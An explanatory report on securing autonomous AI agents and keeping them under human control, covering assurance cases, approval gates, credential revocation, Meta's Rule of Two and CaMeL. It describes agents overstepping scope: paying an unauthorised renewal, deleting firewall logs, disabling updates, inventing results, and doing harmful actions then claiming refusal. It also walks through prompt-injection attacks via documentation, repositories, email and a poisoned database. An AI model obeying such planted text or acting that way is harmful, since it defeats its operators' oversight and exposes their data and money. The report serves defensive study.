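# Security assurance for autonomous AI agents: how people keep control of testing and deployment as agents multiply

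## What do security assurance and human control mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) pursues a goal someone gave it by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, draft replies to customers and process invoices. Security assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that an agent will stay within its authorised limits, even if an attacker interferes with it, it makes a mistake, or it does more than anyone asked. Human control is people's actual ability to set an agent's limits, approve or refuse its actions, see what it does, stop it and withdraw its access.

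Evaluators already apply security assurance to operating systems, network devices and computer chips, but it is not obvious how much of the method carries over to AI agents. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put questions of this kind to industry and researchers in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that worry about those threats is holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

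### How an agent works

OpenAI's technical post *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the simple cycle at the centre of an agent, with the company's programming agent, Codex, as the example. A user's request goes to the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command, read a file or look up a record. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes many times, until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, and control goes back to the user.

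NIST similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

A chatbot's output is only its message, while an agent's output also includes whatever its tool calls have changed. OpenAI points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, and that its closing message is little more than a notice that the work is finished. This matters for security because a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent has already acted by the time anyone reads its closing message. NIST drew the same distinction, limiting its request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves.

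OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams published in August, warns that a harness does not in itself isolate anything, and that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. The harness may run on an employee's laptop while the model runs in the provider's data centre, so that two organisations each operate part of one agent. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, what the agent can reach also depends on attached files, memory, connected applications, the permissions set in each source system and the way the agent logs in.

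### The invoice agent

The enterprise guide also gives an example that illustrates most of the difficulty. A company's invoice-processing agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, which could stall its work, so it tries to pay for a renewal. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every component that handles the payment will let it through. Even then, nobody has authorised the renewal, because the agent's job was to process invoices and renewing means entering into a contract.

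OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would each deal with this:

| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved invoice | Reviews and submits it | Checks it against fixed rules and processes it | Interprets the request and processes it with approved tools |
| Subscription renewal | Sees a new commitment and asks a superior | Stops, because no rule covers it | May treat the renewal as part of the job and attempt to pay |
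| What keeps the action in bounds | Approval policy for the role | The rules themselves | Authority limited to the task, and a separate approval step |

The employee stops because she knows what a contract is, and the program stops because its developers never wrote a path to a renewal. An agent can find its own path at the speed of software, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it will stop where the employee or the program would. One good result does not guarantee another. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association that answered NIST's request, notes that agentic systems can produce different outputs from the same input, so an agent that refers the renewal to a manager on Monday may pay for it on Tuesday.

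An agent's scope is the set of actions, systems and data authorised for its task. Scope may be much narrower than what the agent's credentials permit, and an action can fall outside it even when there is no attacker, as in the invoice example. The risks NIST asked about include hostile input, deliberately planted flaws, and models that can behave in ways that threaten a system's security even though nobody has tampered with them.

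### Security and the grounds for claiming it

NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* collects six definitions from different standards. The most useful one defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim has been or will be met. NIST notes in its catalogue of security controls that assurance is relative to a set of specific claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence for them. Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, similarly defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a product meets its stated security requirements.

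Security is a property of the system. In NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), the objective of security is that only intended behaviours and outcomes occur. That can be true of a system that nobody has examined. Suppose two firms run identical invoice agents with identical settings. One firm has kept its test results, configuration records and logs, while the other installed the agent without testing it or keeping records. The agents are equally secure, but only the first firm has grounds to claim that its agent is secure. If its tests were poor, those grounds are weaker than the firm believes.

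NIST similarly distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a belief that something will meet expectations, and people can trust a system whether or not it deserves it. Trustworthiness is the ability to meet those expectations, demonstrated with evidence.

One observed breach shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure. NIST makes this point, citing a 2016 paper by Herley on the unfalsifiability of security claims. A year of uneventful invoice processing shows only that nothing visibly went wrong under that year's conditions. NIST therefore sets a more modest target, "adequately secure". The system must meet a minimum level of security that its stakeholders can tolerate. It must also be as secure as is reasonably practicable, meaning that any further gain in security would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance.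 NIST accepts that this judgement is partly subjective. It adds that compliance with a set of criteria can support the judgement but is not enough on its own. Tests of individual parts are also not enough, because security is a property of the whole system.

Under Common Criteria, the owner of an asset has to be able to show that the controls are correct, meaning they do what they are supposed to do, and sufficient, meaning that doing so counters the threat. A tester could confirm in an afternoon that a spending limit on the invoice agent blocks every payment above the threshold. The limit would be correct but still insufficient against the renewal, which costs less than the threshold.

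### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that links a security claim to the evidence and assumptions that support it. A bare outline for the invoice agent might look like this.

- Claim: the agent cannot commit the company to a new contract unless a manager approves.
- Argument: all payments go through one payment service, and that service holds any payment without a matching purchase order until a manager releases it.
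- Evidence: the service's configuration, and records of tests in which the agent attempted renewals and the service held every one.
- Assumptions: the agent has no other way to pay or to accept terms, and nobody has changed the service's rules since the tests.

Much of the value of writing the argument out like this is that people who did not build the system can challenge it. A reviewer might ask whether the agent also has a web browser. If it does, it could perhaps accept a vendor's terms by clicking a button, without making a payment. The claim would then fail because of a faulty assumption, even though every test record is accurate.

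NIST also says the claims should come from the security objectives, independently of how the system turned out and what evidence exists. This makes it harder for a developer to test first and then pick a claim to fit the results. NIST also requires someone to keep the case up to date as the system changes.

### Five powers

Human control breaks down into setting limits, approving, observing, stopping and withdrawing access. Any one of them can fail while the other four work.

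Setting limits means deciding what the task covers before the agent starts and having something other than the model enforce that decision. An instruction to the agent is a weak limit. OpenAI writes that instructions may guide behaviour while independent controls provide containment.

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits for a decision by someone or something other than the agent. If a fixed rule or another model decides, no person has controlled that action, though a person may have chosen the rule. When a person decides, the quality of the decision depends on what she sees. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination, because they learn very little from the name of a familiar service. Approval also covers only the action being approved. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads customer cases and drafts a reply,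 and a person approves the reply before it goes out. By then the agent has already read the sensitive records, which might still leave the company by another permitted path.

OpenAI's minimum record for observation lists the person or system that started the work, the agent and its task, each tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the actual result. Recording the result lets an investigator distinguish attempts that a control blocked from those that went through. Without such a record, people hold the other powers partly in name only, because a manager who cannot see what an agent is doing has no particular reason to stop it.

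Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate actions. An agent usually works with tokens, which are temporary digital passes that other services accept. If an operator ends the task, a token that the agent has already given to another service may keep working. If the operator cancels the credential instead, work already under way may continue until it finishes. Neither action recovers money that has left the account. OpenAI recommends that responders be able to do both and then check that the work has stopped.

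### How closely people are involved

People can hold all five powers and still use them very differently. The invoice agent could run under any of three distinct arrangements.

An approver decides whether to allow each action before it takes effect. For example, a clerk who releases every payment by hand is an approver, and the agent can't make payments faster than she can review them.

A supervisor lets the agent proceed, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. Here the clerk watches payments as the agent makes them and can halt them. Her control depends on noticing the renewal among the routine payments and stopping it before it completes, and she may have only seconds to do so.

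A policy-setter sets the rules in advance and reviews the results afterwards. For example, a finance director might approve a vendor list in January and read a summary in February. Between those dates, the rules are her only control over the agent, so she learns of any gap in them from its consequences.

OpenAI's guide has a measure that helps compare these roles. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. With the approver, it is limited to what she has released, at least for payments. With the supervisor, it is whatever the agent can finish before she reacts, and with the policy-setter, it is the worst outcome the rules allow.

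One agent can work under several arrangements at once. OpenAI's own answer to the renewal problem lets routine invoices through under policy but holds new commitments for approval. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten's survey of the filings to NIST, lists human oversight tiered by risk among the most repeated requests. This approach doesn't solve the hard problem of telling routine actions from consequential ones. If a renewal is mistaken for an ordinary invoice, it never reaches the person who would have refused it.

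### Why one agent with many tasks is hard to assure

Assurance applies to a specific thing in a specific state. Common Criteria calls that thing the target of evaluation and requires a clear statement of its boundary. An operating system, for instance, can be configured in ways that break the requirements, so the evaluation covers only the configurations that the system's guidance permits. Everything outside the boundary is the operational environment, which the evaluators assume to be correct and do not check. The standard also warns against presenting an evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

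All of these rules are harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. A security claim about such an agent holds for a specific model version, harness, set of tools, environment and kind of task, and all five change.

The model can change while the product keeps its name. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness is not tied to one model, so two people who say they use Codex may be running quite different agents. The harness, which manages how much text the model receives, changes too, and an update that trims old text differently could remove an instruction that a test result depended on.

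An outside update can change what a tool is able to do, as in OpenAI's example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write. Access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages out of the company are each a risk, but an agent with both can disclose the data in a way that neither tool allows alone. Ten tools that an administrator can switch on or off separately give 1,024 possible sets, and three model versions raise that to 3,072 configurations, not counting differences in environment or task. BSA, a software industry group, told NIST that the way agents switch between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

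Evaluators of a conventional product can state an assumption about its environment, such as a secure facility for generating keys, and ask the customer to meet it. But an agent's environment includes emails, documents and web pages written by strangers, and their text goes directly into the model's input and affects what it does next. Assuming that this material is harmless would leave out a large part of the security problem.

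The kind of task matters most, because scope depends on it. Paying for the subscription is out of scope for the invoice agent, but the same tool call with the same credentials is in scope for an agent whose job is to keep the company's software licences current. A tester can't tell whether an agent "wrongly pays for renewals" until someone has specified the task, and a company that gives one agent forty different tasks has to define its scope for each one. Good results on one task are weak evidence that the agent will stay in scope on another.

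At the start of 2026, it was an open question how much protection remained after each kind of change. NIST asked respondents whether controls become more or less effective as model capability, scaffolding, tools, deployment and use case change. OpenAI advises starting with a narrow, clearly defined purpose and reviewing a deployment again whenever it gains new tools, new data, more autonomy or a new execution environment.

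Some claims hold up better than others when an agent's model changes. If the payment service holds every payment without a purchase order, that rule stays in place, and the main thing to check is whether the new version has any way around the service. If the claim is that the model will refer contracts to a manager on its own, someone has to run the tests again, because the earlier results apply only to the old model.

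## How can an agent's security fail, and which controls limit the damage?

An agent can act outside its scope because an attacker steers it, because it has more authority than its task needs (or someone steals that authority), or because it overreaches without an attacker. The harmful tool call may look the same in each case, but the cause matters because a control that stops one kind of failure can be useless against another.

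### An attacker steers the agent

Prompt injection works because a harness sends the model a single text, in which nothing reliably separates the parts the model should obey from the parts it should only work on. An instruction in a stranger's email can therefore act like an instruction from the user. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he named the attack after SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately, but Willison writes that there is no known reliable way to separate them for language models.

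*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to find popular projects and set one up. An attacker has edited one project's documentation to instruct any AI that reads it to download and run a program. When the assistant reads the page, the instruction enters the model's input, the model writes the command, and the harness runs it. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the user.

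A filter might catch the line before the model reads it. But Dehghantanha assumes that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and treats the model's output as code from an untrusted source. On that assumption, the dependable control is one that can stop a command after the model issues it. Here, that would be a sandbox that cannot connect to the attacker's server, or a rule that blocks programs nobody has approved.

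Memory makes an injection last longer. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, point out that an attacker who writes to those notes can influence an agent's plans long after the original contact. Suppose a forged email leads the invoice agent to record that a supplier has changed its bank account. Restarting the agent does not help, because the next run reads the same note. Keeping separate memories for separate users and tasks limits how far the false entry can spread. A payment service that checks the account number against the official vendor record, rather than the agent's memory, keeps the money from going to the wrong account.

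Attackers can also exploit tools, because tool descriptions and results go into the model's input. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to legitimate ones. Agents are also more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A register of approved tools and versions keeps out these imitations. It doesn't protect against an attacker who compromises the supplier of an approved tool, so the organisation also has to restrict what each approved tool can access.

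### The agent has too much authority, or someone steals it

The Five Eyes agencies describe an organisation that lets an agent manage procurement. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because every action uses a trusted identity and the logs look normal.

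Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them. The attacker got in through a low-risk tool, and the damage was large only because of the agent's permissions. If the agent had been able to prepare payments but not approve them, the same break-in would have left suspicious drafts waiting for approval.

In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The attack needs no compromised software or instructions hidden in a document. It succeeds because the agent has the access to delete the logs and no control checks whether the employee has the authority to order it.

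Checking permissions only once causes a similar problem. In a customer-support scenario, an agent's software checks the agent's permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored answer. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions because nothing checks the individual requests. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking authorisation at each call would have interrupted the first step, and separating the agents' environments would have interrupted the second.

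Attackers can also steal the secret keys or tokens that an agent uses to log in to services. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that these credentials are easiest to steal when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods or share them among several agents. An attacker who has them can act as the agent without using its model, so the model's training and instructions can't prevent this.

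### Nobody attacks, and the agent still goes too far

An agent whose goal is to keep a server running as long as possible might switch off security updates, because updates require restarts. The Five Eyes agencies use this example to explain specification gaming, where a system achieves the goal as written while defeating its purpose. An injection filter would not catch this, because the request is legitimate. The credentials are also valid, and the agent may well need permission to change update settings for other reasons.

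The same thing happens with the invoice agent's subscription renewal. The control that interrupts it has to apply to the action itself, either as a server rule that keeps security updates on or as required approval before any change to them. Telling the agent to respect security might also help, but the agent has already misread one instruction.

Agents can also overreach by doing too much. In the agencies' scenario for connected agents, a small flaw in the coordinating software makes agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, agents invent the missing results, and other agents treat them as real. Limits on running time, tool calls and delegation interrupt such failures early, even before anyone knows the cause.

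OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten list of risks for agentic applications that is a useful check on these causes. The list includes hijacked goals and poisoned memory, which come from attackers, and identity and privilege abuse, which is a failure of authority. Two other entries fit less neatly. The identity-software company Auth0 summarises OWASP's "rogue agents" as compromised agents that act outside their intended scope. That description excludes the invoice agent, which went too far without anyone compromising it. "Human-agent trust exploitation" means using an agent's persuasive, human-like manner to talk people into unsafe actions. It targets the person at the approval gate and can succeed even if every technical limit on the agent works.

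### The coding agent and its blast radius

OpenAI's enterprise guide defines two measures in addition to the maximum completed effect. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the enforced controls in place. An agent can have a very large reachable surface and still have a small blast radius, as the guide's coding agent shows.

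A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for somebody else to accept or reject. The repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test.

In the first case, the agent runs with the developer's own login, has open internet access and can merge its own changes. It can therefore reach every repository the developer can open. If the model obeys the text, the agent runs the package on the developer's machine, removes the security test and merges the altered code into the main version. If the company releases merged code automatically, the worst outcome is that customers receive compromised software.

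In OpenAI's version, a dependency policy blocks the package and the repository's rules block the unsafe change. The agent's credentials let it propose code but not merge it, and network controls limit where it can send data. These controls don't make the model better at resisting the hostile text, and it may still try to obey, but the most it can complete is a draft change. The possible damage is some wasted time plus any harm from a bad proposal that a reviewer accepts, so it depends partly on how carefully reviewers read.

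However, the agent can still read the private code, and nobody can undo a disclosure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. The same risk applies to any permitted destination that accepts free text. A team assessing the coding agent would have to check what each approved destination accepts.

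### Controls from the start of a task to its end

The controls work as a sequence, and each one covers for failures in the others.

The organisation first gives the agent its own identity. The Five Eyes agencies want every agent to have unique cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted register, and they want services to refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. OpenAI also advises against treating an agent as if it were the employee it works for. If the coding agent used the developer's login, an investigator could not tell which of them had changed a file, and cancelling the login would lock out both.

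When the developer assigns the task, the system creates a task token that records who asked, which running copy of the agent is doing the work, and what it may do. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular action on a particular resource, such as reading this repository or opening a draft. A credential manager can keep long-lived secrets out of the model's input, so that injected text can't get the model to reveal them. If the bug turns out to involve a second repository, the agent must pause until someone decides whether to extend its access.

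The agent works in a sandbox. File and process controls stop its commands from affecting the host machine or other work running alongside it, and limits on outgoing traffic restrict where it can send data. Both kinds of control apply whatever the reason for a command, including injected instructions and mistakes.

A sandbox can't verify that a permitted action makes business sense. OpenAI therefore recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to where an action takes effect, for instance in the payment system or the code repository. An agent may reach the same resource through a tool, a command line or a browser. A check at the resource covers all of these routes, including those that a check in one tool would miss.

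Approval gates are for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. This rule follows from the renewal example, in which the agent's judgement about what counts as routine failed. OpenAI adds that approval should grant permission only for a limited time, so that one unusual decision doesn't become a standing permission.

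Records have to tie each action to whoever authorised it. In the procurement scenario, an investigator reading a log with only the agent's name would see a trusted agent approving a payment. If the log also named the person behind the task, the investigator might see that no employee had asked for the payment. The agencies want logs kept where agents have no write access, and they want a person to approve any request to delete log entries. That would have stopped the firewall deletion even if every earlier check had failed.

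#### Stopping and revoking

Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations because different systems control them. Whoever manages the execution environment can end the agent's process, but its access depends on the service that issued the credentials and on every resource that accepts them. A resource may accept a valid token without checking whether the agent still exists, so another agent or a thief with a copy of the token can keep using it after the agent has been stopped.

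OpenAI's procedure for a suspected compromise is to stop issuing credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, pass the revocation on to other systems and then check that delegated work has stopped. Short credential lifetimes limit the damage if a resource misses the revocation message, because a ten-minute token will still expire within ten minutes. With a key that lasts a year, the organisation depends entirely on the message getting through. Narrow credentials let responders cancel the dangerous permission and leave the rest of the company's agents working.

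### Enforced limits and advisory ones

A limit is enforced if it holds even when the model doesn't follow it. For example, if an agent's credentials don't include permission to merge code, the repository will reject any merge the agent attempts with them. The instruction "Do not merge code" is not an enforced limit, because a model can fail to follow it.

A second model that reviews the agent's actions is harder to classify as enforced or advisory. A company can have the harness block everything the reviewer rejects. That block is enforced, but a model still decides what to reject, and text that misled the agent might mislead the reviewer too. OpenAI counts review models as advisory. They can point out ambiguity and recommend human review, but they should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

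Willison argues more harshly that a detector which catches 99 per cent of injections fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. This argument is strong where an attacker can keep trying, but it applies much less to accidental failures, because nobody is searching for a misunderstanding that will get past the reviewing model. A model that catches most accidental overreach could be well worth having, provided that enforced limits guard against the worst outcomes.

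### Meta's Rule of Two

Some designs go further and restrict what untrusted text can cause an agent to do, however the model interprets it. Researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations catalogued several of these designs. The patterns deliberately sacrifice some of the usefulness of agents for security, and "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

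The simplest version is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to an attacker. The attack requires all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If a job needs all three properties in one session, someone has to supervise it through approvals or another reliable check.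 An agent may also change its configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

When an organisation applies the rule properly, no unsupervised session contains the full path from hostile text through private data to an outside effect. But Meta says that the rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly click through a warning. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and its post has no measurements of how much the restrictions reduce the work agents complete. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses fit the rule badly, such as background processes where stopping for approval would be disruptive.

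The rule's categories also leave gaps. An agent with A and C but no private data can still do damage. The assistant that obeyed a line in a project's documentation didn't need any secrets to run a harmful program. Whether the rule covers such an agent depends on how broadly a company reads "sensitive systems" in property B. "Trusted sender" is also an unreliable category, since attackers take over the accounts of friends and colleagues. And because the rule applies to one session at a time, companies have to treat stored memory and messages from other agents as untrustworthy input whenever outside text may have influenced them. Otherwise a hostile instruction can pass from one session to the next without the rule catching it.

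### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets an agent combine all three properties but changes how the agent plans. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which processes it without access to tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without access to their contents.

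An attacker can still exploit this split by changing the data that the plan relies on. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the agent follows the plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

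CaMeL closes this gap in four steps.

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before the agent reads anything from outside.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model wherever the plan needs something extracted from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, which it calls capabilities, to each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a tagged value carries the history along.
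4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. An address from the meeting notes counts as untrusted, so unless it is already on an approved list the system refuses to send or asks the user.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan that the user's instruction and other trusted information have fixed in advance. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. If a user tells the agent to pay any invoice marked "approved", a forged mark can still trigger a payment. The quarantined model can also return a misleading summary, which may cause harm depending on the policies. The guarantee therefore covers much less than correct behaviour, but it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

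#### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with injected instructions, "while maintaining comparable task performance". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) got worse results when it reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs (66.7 per cent) with its policy checks off and 18 (37.5 per cent) with them on. No attack succeeded with the checks on, though hardly any did with them off. The sample is small, and the margins of error on both completion rates exceed 20 percentage points.

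Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks, using systems in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Task success was 21.6 percentage points lower on average with CaMeL, even though the researchers had set no security policies that could cause refusals. The privileged model has to write a program for handling data it has not seen, and it can't adjust the plan as freely when the data differs from what it expected. The researchers had to document the format of every tool's output beforehand just to get reasonable results. Success fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which suggests that better planners lose less.

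The two results come from different tasks and models, so they should not be added together. They do show that planning without seeing the data and enforcing policies on it each have a separate drawback. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, partly because the programs CaMeL writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

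Other objections concern the guarantee itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that when a CaMeL program fails, the system retries in a loop outside the interpreter that checks policies. Error messages from the failed attempt may contain traces of untrusted data, but the new attempt starts with no record of them. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce this risk but offers no formal guarantee. The same paper objects that CaMeL's rules for tracking data exist only as Python code, which is hard to audit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also argues that features of Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a competing system, which completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its own checks on. It achieved this partly by letting the planning model declare in advance that it will accept certain untrusted data, and the paper acknowledges that overusing this option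 could let injections through.

In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write the security policies and keep them up to date. Under a strict policy, users must approve many harmless actions, and users who see too many requests start agreeing to all of them. A looser policy requires fewer approvals but gives less protection. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen, but says that anything requiring end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

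#### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several protected agents work together. They built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

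The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the text as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. The coordinator then put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. A CaMeL agent trusts its user's request, and here the user was the coordinator, so the notification agent treated the instruction as a trusted command and sent the applicants' details to the outside address as well as to the colleague.

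The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use one tool's output in their next request. An agent with such a tool can put the output into an instruction to an agent below it. If there is no agent below, it can return the output to the agent above, which can include it in a second instruction. In either case, there is some user request that lets untrusted text shape an agent's plan.

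The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for communicating with each other. One carries instructions for the receiving agent's planner, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, with its tags intact, that the planner never sees. Multi-CaMeL reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The experiments again ran without data policies, so they support the claim about plans but don't show how well the full system would work with those policies switched on.

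### The Five Eyes guidance compared

The Five Eyes agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, is more cautious than the companies' advice. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Most of the individual controls match OpenAI's. The guidance differs more on how much an organisation should let agents do and what it may rely on as a check.

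| | Five Eyes agencies | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set the limit | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | A narrow purpose at first, wider access as evidence builds up | No more than two of the three properties without supervision |
| Failures without an attacker | Covered, including specification gaming and cascading errors | Covered, including mistakes and excessive agency | Outside the rule |
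| A second model as a check | Several agents for moderate stakes, with a person added for high stakes | Useful advice, but never the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically | Under research as a possible way to meet the supervision requirement |

The agencies' ceiling on tasks is simple to state and gives some protection against failures nobody has thought of, but it is harder to apply. The risk of a task depends partly on what the agent can reach. An agent assigned to install patches, for example, is not low-risk if it can also delete firewall logs. The ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the document's opening, which says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Using several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions may be unreliable too, because agents that run on the same model or read the same hostile text may all make the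 same mistake.

The agencies go further than the companies in questioning whether an organisation needs the agent at all. They suggest that eliminating a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it. Where organisations do deploy agents, the agencies want them to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for live monitoring, records of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

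The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are cautious partly because they doubt existing evaluations. They write that these evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that the resulting gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

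## What does a security test of an agent prove?

A security test shows what an agent did on particular tasks, with or without an attack. Whether the agent will behave the same way in deployment depends on how closely its tasks there resemble the test. The Five Eyes agencies' doubts about validation are largely about whether that resemblance is close enough.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a forged email can make the invoice agent pay a stranger. She fills a simulated mailbox and payment service with ordinary-looking records and writes a legitimate request, such as "process this morning's invoices". She then adds the attack, an email with instructions to replace a supplier's bank account with the attacker's. In the scenario, the user who makes the request is unaware of this email.

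The agent runs as it would at work, and the simulated services record every change. When the agent finishes, the tester checks whether it processed the invoices, to measure usefulness, and whether any money went to the attacker's account, to measure security. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker gets what he wanted. Some testers instead use the share of individual attempts that succeed, which can give a very different number for the same agent.

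She needs both scores because an agent that never opened an email would resist every attack but process no invoices. An agent that processes every invoice and also pays the attacker is worse for the user, because the finished work looks fine.

An agent's closing message is a poor guide to whether it passed a security test. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. A tester who read only the refusal would have recorded a pass. After each test, the platform instead runs a program that inspects the simulated services, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through. Many other evaluations use a language model to judge the run, and people have to catch its errors.

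The result of a test also depends on its scoring rule. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieved the malicious goal. If the goal was a payment, an agent that changed the bank details but had not yet paid would count as having resisted the attack.

### AgentDojo and DecodingTrust-Agent

AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark that researchers later used to test CaMeL, places its injected instructions in the output of an agent's tools. Chen and colleagues object that the tools are synthetic and their outputs fixed in advance, with the malicious instruction added at the end. They were promoting a replacement, but the objection is fair, because a command at the end of a document is easier to recognise than a forged email thread in which the user seems to have already approved something. An agent that ignores the command may well be deceived by the thread.

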